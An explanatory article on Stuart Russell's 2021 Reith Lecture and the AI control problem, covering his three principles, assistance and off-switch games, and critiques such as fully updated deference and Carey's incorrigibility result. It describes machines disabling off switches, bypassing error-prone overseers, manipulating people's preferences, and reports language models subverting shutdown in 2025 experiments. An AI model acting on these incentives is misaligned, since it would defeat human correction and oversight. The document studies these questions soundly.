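# Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture "AI: A Future for Humans"

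## The lecture and the control problem

"AI: A Future for Humans" is the last of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's four 2021 Reith Lectures, a series titled "Living With Artificial Intelligence". The Reith Lectures, the BBC's main annual lecture series, began in 1948 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell and are named after John Reith, the BBC's first Director-General. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote with Peter Norvig *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley, he was the first computer scientist invited to give the lectures (*Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer*, 2021).

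The BBC recorded the fourth lecture in Newcastle upon Tyne in autumn 2021. The National Innovation Centre for Data, which helps businesses acquire data skills, hosted the event (UK Research and Innovation, *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives*, 2021). Radio 4 broadcast the lecture on the morning of 22 December 2021 and repeated it in March 2022.

The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, an article that accompanied the series, summarises each lecture in a line. In the first, Russell asked how AI could transform the world and whether people's fears of it are well founded. In the second, he warned against autonomous weapons and argued for a system of global control. The third was about the future of work once machines can do most jobs. The fourth was about power. According to the summary on its programme page, the BBC's *AI: A Future for Humans* (2021), Russell proposed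 that the field abandon its usual way of building AI and adopt a new one based on three principles, the main one being that a machine should not assume it knows people's true objectives.

That is a lot to ask of a field whose usual method has worked well. Russell asks for it because of what he thinks would happen if that method were applied to machines more capable than people. He set out the argument at length in an essay published a few months after the broadcast.

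### Objectives, preferences and utility

General-purpose AI can quickly learn to perform well across the full range of tasks that people can perform. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, warns against picturing this as a point on a single scale of intelligence, since a search engine has excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program the reverse. He therefore does not expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. By the time one system can handle every kind of task, its speed and memory will already have put it far ahead of people on many of them.

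Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as travel time, and searches for the route that minimizes it. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, which scores each thing that happens, and learns the behaviour that produces the highest total score. Control theory, statistics and economics work the same way. Russell traces the approach to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given.

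His word for what people actually care about is preferences, and he uses it in a technical sense: a person's ranking of complete possible futures, including uncertain ones. The ranking covers whole courses of events, and much of it concerns things the person has never put into words. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that ranking. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a sufficiently consistent ranking always has such numbers behind it. Give the best future a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a person finds some middling future exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. A rational agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

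EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, each weighted by its probability given the action.

The formula doesn't specify where U comes from. A person already has it, but somebody has to write it down for a machine of the standard kind.

### The argument step by step

The control problem is the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, was pessimistic about it. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester he predicted that machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a radio talk the same year he discussed controlling machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, but took little comfort from the idea.

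Turing gives little explanation of how his prediction would come true. In the passage, he describes machines conversing with each other to sharpen their wits and mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Russell believes Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives at odds with human benefit, but that is Russell's interpretation, and the explanation is better credited to Russell and his contemporaries.

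1. People will build machines more capable than themselves.
2. Those machines will pursue the objectives that people give them.
3. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
4. So a more capable machine will pursue something that people do not want, and it will resist interference, because a stop would defeat its objective.

Russell argues that people will build such machines because there is so much money to be made and there is no known physical barrier. He estimates that raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living would lift world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain with a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion. Incentives of that size will keep the research going. In 2022 he still thought that general-purpose AI needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, but his argument doesn't depend on when such AI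 arrives.

The premise that machines will pursue the objectives people give them describes engineering practice. It is the only premise designers are free to change, so Russell aims his proposal at it.

Russell's argument depends mainly on the claim that people cannot state what they want. In one of his examples from the Reith series, which the BBC article retells, a future climate conference, COP36, asks an AI system for help with ocean acidification. The delegates know the danger of narrow objectives and have tried to allow for it, but the system finds a chemical reaction that solves the problem and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

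Suppose a plan removes *x* units of acidity and leaves *y* units of oxygen. People's utility depends on both, but the machine's objective depends only on *x* and the side effects the delegates thought to list, which did not include oxygen. If a slow plan removes 90 units of acidity and leaves the air unharmed, while a fast plan removes 91 and ruins the air, the machine picks the fast one. Its objective omits *y*, so even a slight gain in *x* outweighs any loss of *y*. The delegates can add oxygen to the list, but the same problem then arises with the next thing they forgot.

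Russell made the general point in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat...* (2020). He said that an optimiser typically pushes quantities missing from its objective to extreme values, because doing so gets it more of the quantities the objective includes. Listing more human values in the objective helps only a little. No such list includes the colour of the sky, since nobody proposes to change it, yet many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

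"Completely and correctly" is a strict standard, though, and failing to meet it is not enough to cause disaster. A route planner whose objective differs slightly from what its user wants delays that user by five minutes. The harm grows with the machine's power and the range of things it can affect, so the argument applies only to systems that are both very capable and free to act in the wider world. In *If We Succeed*, Russell calls Turing's future "almost inevitable" under the standard model. In the debate, however, he said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, followed by either a remedy or strong restrictions. The two statements are consistent if the first is a forecast of what happens under the standard model and the second allows for people abandoning that model in time.

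The claim that a machine will resist being switched off comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Russell illustrates it in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. Suppose success scores 1 and failure 0, and the robot estimates a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch, its score is 1, minus any penalty for disabling it. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch whenever the penalty is less than 0.1. It does this because being switched off would stop it from fetching the coffee, not because it fears death.

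Pinker objected in the debate that plenty of complex systems do nothing to preserve themselves. His phone does not resist when he drops it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. The phone is a fair example of what the argument leaves out, since it covers only machines that choose among plans by predicting their results. The bee is a weaker counterexample because its behaviour serves the colony, and its death sometimes does too. Omohundro's reasoning implies that a system will protect itself only where survival helps its objective. Survival helps with most objectives that people would give a machine.

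The argument requires only a highly competent machine and people who describe their preferences imperfectly. The machine does not need consciousness, resentment or a wish to rule. Russell says the dangerous objectives are ones "that we ourselves have inserted". He compares the situation to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third wish is always to undo the first two. The genie in those stories does as it is told and bears no grudge.

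### Would a clever machine not know what people meant?

Pinker makes the best-known objection in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he calls scenarios of this kind "self-refuting". They require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In his view, weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are what intelligence is, rather than extras that engineers might forget to install. He therefore thinks a machine that drowned a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level would be too stupid to threaten civilisation.

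Russell's answer is clearest in his reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had similarly argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell grants that the machine may well be aware that its plan causes problems for people. But those problems involve things that people left out of its objective, so "they are none of its concern".

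The reply depends on distinguishing two parts of a machine that the word "intelligent" lumps together. One part predicts what will follow from each plan, including how people will feel about it, and the other scores those predictions. The system in the COP36 story could have correctly predicted that people would mind losing a quarter of their oxygen, but its choice of plan depended on the score. Similarly, a confidence trickster understands his victim's wishes extremely well and does not act on them. In a machine of the standard kind, better understanding could even make matters worse, because a system that foresees people's objections can also foresee that they will try to switch it off.

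Pinker's own essay contains the premise Russell needs. A few paragraphs before the objection, Pinker dismisses the fear that clever machines will want to dominate, insisting that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If so, a wish to do what people meant is extraneous too, and somebody has to put it there. One can define intelligence so that a machine counts as intelligent only if it acts on people's intentions. Russell responded in the debate that this definition makes the issue disappear without explaining how to build such a machine.

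So the objection fails as a claim about what intelligence guarantees. Pinker's second objection, about engineers, holds up better. In *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he accuses Russell of imagining an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announcing that it must have safeguards. He argues that engineers don't design a car only to go fast. They also give it brakes and a muffler, and test it before they sell it, so they would have no reason to give an untested machine with one goal control of the planet.

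Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a thousand weighted goals still add up to a single ranking of futures, and the question is whether that ranking matches people's own. He also argued that testing is weaker than it sounds. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic circuitry. To test a machine that acts on the whole world, one would have to simulate the world and every way the machine might use it. He said the safety culture Pinker trusts consists of people pointing out how designs can fail, and that "with AI, the standard model is the failure mode".

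The two are closer here than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both want machines that take account of what people mean. Pinker expects ordinary engineering to gradually produce such machines, provided that people build tools for particular problems and avoid building all-powerful optimisers. Russell thinks that ordinary engineering, as AI researchers practise it, starts in the wrong place by writing down a fixed objective. Pinker's objection also contains a useful hint. If a capable machine can work out what people want, designers could have it pursue that instead of an objective they wrote down beforehand, which is close to what Russell proposes.

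### Where the proposal came from

Russell reached this view gradually. The first edition of his textbook with Norvig, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. The book still taught the standard model through three editions, and Russell accepted some responsibility for that in the debate with Pinker. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had decided that the question of what happens if AI succeeds was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November, he told an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

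Russell developed the remedy during a sabbatical in Paris. According to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, he was on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience. A machine with that purpose could never be certain it had the details right and would have to keep learning them. He could build on his work since 1998 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by observing what they do.

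Russell had published the three principles by June 2016, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a one-page article in Scientific American. The article also introduced a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it fails to account for the cat's sentimental value, an example he used again in the Reith Lectures five years later. Also in 2016, Russell and three colleagues published a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without being given that person's objective. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) combined the argument and the mathematics for general readers. In the 2016 principles, the machine's task was to realise human "values"; from 2019, Russell replaced that word with "preferences".

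## The three principles and why an uncertain machine would defer

Russell's remedy is to change the objective that designers give a machine. He states it as three principles, which his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats in the same wording as *Human Compatible*. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Fitton, 2022) quotes the same principles from the Reith Lectures.

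The first principle is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The word "only" rules out both interests of the machine's own and proxies for what people want, such as clicks on a social media site. The principle does not require obedience, because an order is only evidence, sometimes poor, of what a person prefers.

The second principle is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This rules out the standard model's practice of writing down an objective and treating it as complete. Russell points out that in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a system knows for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions. He finds it unclear why most of them kept assuming that it knows the objective for certain.

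The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Designers therefore cannot treat their own opinion of what is good for people as final. Behaviour here includes speech, writing, everyday choices and reaching for an off switch.

### Asimov's laws

Russell said in the lectures, as Fitton quotes him, that he chose to have three principles "partly in deference to the Three Laws of Robotics", which come from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

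People take Asimov's laws seriously as policy. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, an episode of a podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck (2021) says that journalists and policymakers often tell him Asimov has already solved machine ethics. According to one summary of the series, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, the EU asked Russell whether the laws could become actual law, and he answered that they were illogical and unworkable.

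Asimov's laws would not work. Driving a passenger to her office, for example, exposes her to a small risk of injury. Read strictly, the First Law puts avoiding any such risk above obeying her order to drive, so a self-driving car should refuse to move and perhaps also stop her from walking. Russell's machine would instead try to act on her own preferences, which include a trade-off between risk and getting to work.

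Russell also needs no law of self-preservation. A household robot is useful to its owner only while it works, so the first principle already gives it a reason to maintain itself. That reason disappears when the owner would be better off with the robot switched off. Under Asimov's Third Law, by contrast, a robot has a standing duty to survive, which gives it a reason to stay out of reach of someone who has not yet ordered it to stop.

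### The assistance game

An assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), expresses the principles mathematically. The simplest version has two players, a person and a machine.

1. The person has a utility function, which she knows and the machine does not. Both players receive the same payoff, namely her utility.
2. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each utility function she might have.
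3. The person acts. The machine observes her and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising those of the utility functions that make her behaviour likely.
4. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected utility for her, taking into account what it could still learn before committing itself.

The person knows the machine is there, so she may act differently than she would alone, for instance by demonstrating something slowly. Russell says she and the machine can develop unprogrammed conventions for communicating about preferences.

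Uncertainty affects the machine's behaviour only if it might learn more. Russell concedes in the essay that a machine with no prospect of further evidence can replace its range of guesses with their average, which gives it a fixed objective again.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reduces the assistance game to a single decision. The machine has one possible action, worth U to the person. She knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

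Suppose she chooses well, allowing the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, U or 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without her. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

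Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +50 to a person with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Deferring to the person has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Deferring is worth 20 more than acting at once because the person prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 50.

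For the coffee-fetching robot, a press of the switch meant only a lower score, but in the off-switch game it is a sign that the action would have done harm, because the person pressing the switch knows U. If lightning tripped the switch 40 per cent of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the machine would do better to act at once, which is worth 10.

### Side effects

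A machine cannot ask about everything, and its plans may affect things that nobody thinks to mention. In its description of the lecture, the BBC calls Russell's machines "minimally invasive". Russell explains in the essay that they will generally avoid changing features of the world if they do not know how people value those features.

In the example of the two plans for the oceans, suppose the machine assigns a 10 per cent probability to people caring about oxygen, and that if they do, losing it would be as bad as 1,000 units of acidity. The fast plan removes one more unit of acidity than the slow one, but the expected harm from losing oxygen is equivalent to 100 units, so the machine picks the slow one.

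Uncertainty alone would not make the machine so careful, since people might, as far as it knows, prefer less oxygen. It also needs evidence that the present state of things is worth keeping. Russell credits the result to 2019 work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the initial state of the world. People have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unexplained feature is more likely to be there for a reason than to be a nuisance. Russell adds that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give her more options. For example, it can unlock a door without knowing where she wants to go.

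Designers can make a machine too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants has a stronger incentive to wait but produces less value for its user, and that the loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from.

### People who make mistakes

Deferring is worth 30 in the example only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch. For a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of deferring is

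σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*,

where *r* measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to U, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Given the person's behaviour, uncertainty favours deferring, and a strong expectation in either direction counts against it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief the machine might hold. If the person in the example chooses wrongly with probability *p*, deferring is worth

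0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 50 − 0.4 × *p* × 50 = 30 − 50*p*.

This beats acting at once, worth 10, only when *p* is below 0.4. The threshold falls as the machine becomes surer that the action is good:

| Machine's confidence | Acting | Deferring | Defers when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 30 − 50*p* | *p* < 0.4 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 − 50*p* | *p* < 0.1 |
| 99% | 49 | 49.5 − 50*p* | *p* < 0.01 |

In every row the threshold equals the machine's chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the machine defers to a person only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

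Wängberg and colleagues also allow different error rates for good and bad actions. Suppose the person approves every good action but lets through a share *p* of bad ones. At 60 per cent confidence, deferring is worth 30 − 20*p*, which never falls below the 10 the machine would get by bypassing her. It therefore has no reason to bypass her even if she approves everything, although her oversight then protects nobody. If she instead blocks every bad action and a share *p* of good ones, deferring is worth 30 − 30*p*, and the machine bypasses her once she blocks more than two-thirds of the good ones. The machine's incentive to bypass a person therefore comes from her blocking too many good actions.

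Even a very small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for a machine to act without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. If the assistant regards every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely, the expected value is 40 if it books at once and 40.5 if it asks first. But if there is a chance of just over 1.2 per cent that her answer misleads it, because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself, booking without asking is the better choice.

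A person's ignorance has the same effect as carelessness. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows U and lets each player see only some of the relevant facts. This is closer to the lecture's case, in which the machine may understand its plan much better than the person who has to approve it.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically model an erring person as someone who minimises her own utility, and that the machine in that model never learns from her. They recast the problem as a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends the other a message about it. Here the person's message is a set of choices between options, which the machine uses to estimate her utilities before it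 acts, does nothing or defers. She reliably picks the better of two very different options but may choose almost at random between two she can hardly tell apart.

They prove that a machine working for a fully rational person always stays under her supervision. With an error-prone person, it does so only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utilities, rather than just a single best guess of the kind an ordinary neural network produces. Even a machine that represents this uncertainty could still bypass her.

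### Fully updated deference

The table also illustrates the main objection to Russell's proposal, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine grows more confident as it learns about people. When its confidence rises from 60 to 99 per cent, the benefit of consulting even an infallible person drops from 20 points to half a point. At 99 per cent, any delay that loses more than half a point outweighs that benefit.

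A capable machine might block its switch even before it is confident, study the person until it knows U, and then decide for itself. At 60 per cent confidence, that plan is worth 30, while deferring now to someone who errs one time in five is worth 20. In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's decision is the only source of information. They warned that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then choose.

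None of this hurts people if the machine learns their preferences correctly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a machine that learns them incorrectly. It is certain that people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Once it learns their favourite colour, it is no longer uncertain, so it has no reason to let them stop it.

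In replies included in the post, Russell says that a machine could be so certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broader prior, it would start out unsure and converge gradually, asking permission along the way. He also argues that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the machine would announce it and let people refuse unless it was already certain of their answer. He adds that if the prior left out people's true utility function but included one that gave them 99.9 per cent of the utility, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

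Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He thinks any learning rule people can now write down would settle on something far from their real values. Even a perfect rule would produce a machine that doesn't accept correction, though it wouldn't need any.

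Russell's point about observing holds in the original game, where people always choose well. It fails for the person who errs one time in five, because she might wrongly stop the observation. Russell's 99.9 per cent figure assumes what is in dispute. As the oxygen example shows, an objective that is almost right can still be disastrous. The post concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether a machine could form a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds.

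### A wrong starting belief

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show that an ordinary programming error could produce such a model. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The machine's code has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error, which would make it score the risky action as 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risk whatever the person says and whatever it learns about her. She therefore loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the other games can add to it.

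Telling the faulty machine to shut down does not help, because it has no reason to obey. If designers hard-wire the machine to stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9, but even that fails if the machine can find a route on which the command never reaches it. Carey says a wrong prior causes the same problem as the sign error, and concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would like a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and gives the machine no incentive to remove it.

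In a similar spirit, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. Asimov ranked his laws in the same way, but strict priority is easier to defend for a shutdown command because such a command, unlike harm, does not come in degrees.

Neth concludes more generally that writing down a correct prior over objectives may be as hard as writing down a correct objective, which was the difficulty Russell began from. Russell partly answers this in the Astral Codex Ten exchange, where he compares guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number with writing a program to calculate it. A method for finding an answer can be much simpler than the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress. A prior is also easier to get right in one respect, because it only has to give the true preferences some probability.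 But when people's signals can mislead, the amount of probability matters too, and a machine with a strange prior may dismiss a sincere "no" as a mistake.

### What "provably" covers

Russell said in the lectures, as quoted by Fitton, that building a high-quality AI system means building one that is "provably beneficial to humans", just as being a good doctor means healing people. A machine is provably beneficial if a mathematical argument shows, under stated assumptions, that it leaves people no worse off by their own preferences. His essay cites two main results of this kind. A machine that solves an assistance game has zero or positive value to people, given certain assumptions about its prior, and a machine uncertain about their preferences has a zero or positive incentive to let them switch it off.

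These theorems are about a model, and they apply to a real machine only if it meets their assumptions. The off-switch result assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and that the person knows what she wants and chooses accordingly. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game machine obeys a shutdown request, including that it can work out the person's values from what it has observed and that she never asks for shutdown needlessly. Neth adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and that a machine that allows for errors in its updating can sometimes rationally refuse free information. He sees a dilemma, because interesting proofs need strong assumptions that may never hold for a real machine, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more machines.

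Trained systems are even further from the model. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about human preferences into a system that learns by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that produces modern AI. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods people can program directly, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does with its search. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiments do not contradict the off-switch theorem, since no one designed those models to solve assistance games, but the theorem also gives no reason to expect those models to allow shutdown. In his essay, Russell treats the completed theory and working products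 based on it, such as digital assistants or household robots, as still to come. He writes that engineers could agree on designs for regulators to require only after that.

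## Learning what people want, and the danger of enfeeblement

Russell proposes that AI systems learn what people want instead of being given a written objective. They would learn from human behaviour, in which Russell includes words, choices and inaction. Someone who watches a robot move her furniture and doesn't object gives it some evidence of what she wants. Artifacts and social structures also provide evidence. A handrail suggests that people dislike falling, and inheritance law suggests what they want for their children. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he also included written records, and warned against relying only on what some people say, because they may be mistaken or acting in bad faith.

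The BBC description of the lecture mentions echoes of the new model in menus, market research and democracy. It doesn't explain the comparison, but the likely reason is that each is a way to serve people without knowing beforehand what they want. A restaurant prints a menu and learns what each diner wants from the order. A company does market research because it could easily make something nobody will buy. Elections gather information about what citizens want and also let them dismiss a government that has got it wrong, so democracy is the closest of the three to a machine with an off switch. These methods can give limited information, though, because diners choose only from what the kitchen offers and voters have to express all their views in one mark on a ballot.

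### Mistakes

People often act against their own preferences, partly because the decisions they face are too complicated for them. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a move that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the machine starts out believing that one player in a thousand wants to lose, and that such a player would certainly make the losing move. If it also assumes that players who want to win never make that move, then as soon as it sees the move it becomes certain that she wanted to lose. If it instead allows that players who want to win make such a move one time in twenty, the probability that she wanted to lose is

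0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent.

Russell answers that the machine must take into account how people actually think, not just make a general allowance for error. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But many chess players would make a move that loses the game by allowing the opponent a forced win fifteen moves later, because they can't see that far ahead.

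People also cope with complexity by organising their behaviour in layers. Someone writing an essay commits to the essay, picks a subtask such as the introduction, and eventually presses a key, without comparing every possible sequence of words. A machine that sees only the keystrokes will struggle to work out what she is trying to do, so Russell thinks it will probably need to understand a good deal about these layers.

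### Telling mistakes from preferences

Knowledge of psychology narrows down the explanations of what someone does, but her behaviour alone cannot single one out. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a general argument for this in 2018. Describe a person by a utility function U and a planner *p*, which turns U into behaviour *p*(U), mistakes included. The machine sees only the behaviour. Now define a second planner, *q*, that treats every utility function as if it were its opposite, so that *q*(U) = *p*(−U). Then

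*q*(−U) = *p*(U).

The left-hand side describes a player who wants to lose but is terrible at losing, and the right-hand side describes one who wants to win and plays fairly well. Both make the same moves in every possible game, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more games. The same moves also fit a player who wants nothing and acts from habit. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because adding two minus signs hardly makes a description more complicated.

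People assume that chess players generally want to win and that someone who groans after a move regrets it, so nobody would seriously believe that a real player is trying to lose and failing. A machine needs similar assumptions, and it can't get them from the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Russell's third principle therefore works only with a theory of how people go wrong. If designers get that theory wrong, the machine starts with a mistaken assumption that more data may never correct, much like the faulty prior in Carey's game.

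### Conflicting and malicious preferences

Most important decisions affect more than one person, and Russell lists how a machine should weigh people's interests among the open research problems. The utility numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived describe one person's preferences, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose a plan raises Ann's utility from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers Ben's from 0.9 to 0.6, so that the total rises by 0.1. If all of Ben's utilities are doubled, he makes the same choices, but his loss is now 0.6 and the total falls by 0.2. Ben's choices can't show which scale is right, so somebody has to decide how to compare his utilities with Ann's.

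Preferences about status make this harder. If every household in a street wants the largest house, a machine can satisfy only one of them, however much it builds.

Some people also want others to suffer. Russell's essay refers to the economist John Harsanyi, who would exclude sadism, envy and malice when adding up people's preferences. Most people would probably agree, but somebody has to make that moral judgement. A machine that learned only from behaviour would find evidence of both malice and kindness, and it couldn't learn from that evidence alone that it should ignore the malice.

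Russell suggested a partial rule in a November 2026 interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. Daily Baltic's English summary, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), reports his proposal that AI systems lacking information should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. The rule would give some protection against a malicious user, but it leaves open how to identify humanity's interests when people disagree about them.

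### Preferences that change

Experience changes what people want. Russell finds it hard to explain how a rational person could allow this, since her future self will be less likely to do what she now prefers. But everyone has to go through such changes, because babies are born without adult preferences. He thinks people acquire many of their preferences by working out which preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them, much as a machine does in inverse reinforcement learning.

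Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as she was in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or as some average of the two. He also warns that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already shape preferences to suit those in power.

Suppose a woman wants to become a concert pianist, and a machine has a 30 per cent chance of helping her succeed. It could instead steer her, over several years, towards wanting to listen to recordings, which it can provide 95 per cent of the time. If the machine scores 1 for satisfying whichever preference she ends up with, its expected score is 0.95 for steering her and 0.3 for helping her.

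Scoring the result by a person's present preferences removes much of the machine's incentive to manipulate her. In Russell's sense, preferences rank complete futures, including those in which somebody has manipulated her, and she probably ranks those low. But a machine that always served present preferences would hold a child to the wishes she had at five. The machine needs to distinguish growing up from manipulation, though both change what a person wants. Russell's essay leaves this problem open.

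### Facts about behaviour and what ought to be done

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that better models of people would not be enough. The argument starts from the philosopher David Hume's observation that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, or may even be trying to influence what the machine does later. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri says more such records will not reveal what the person ought to have chosen.

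Assistance games appear to avoid this by assuming that people have utility functions and using behaviour only to estimate them. Spizzirri replies that the assumption is itself a judgement about values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, the utility function the machine is meant to estimate doesn't exist. Russell's design doesn't allow for this possibility, because it includes uncertainty only about which utility function a person has.

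Hume's point does not defeat Russell's proposal, because Russell doesn't derive an "ought" from behaviour. He states one in his first principle, that the machine is to realise people's preferences. The machine then uses behaviour to answer the factual question of what those preferences are. The principle itself needs an ethical defence that no data can supply, and so do decisions about how to compare Ann with Ben, whether malice counts and which changes of mind are legitimate. Spizzirri is right that designers cannot avoid value judgements on these matters.

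Accommodating Berlin's point requires changing the mathematics. Designers can let a machine represent a person as having no ranking between certain options, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend. Spizzirri objects that the machine must still choose when it acts, and that asking a person every time would take too much human effort. Asking about every small decision would indeed take too much effort, but a machine could ask only about the important ones.

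### A test in Minecraft

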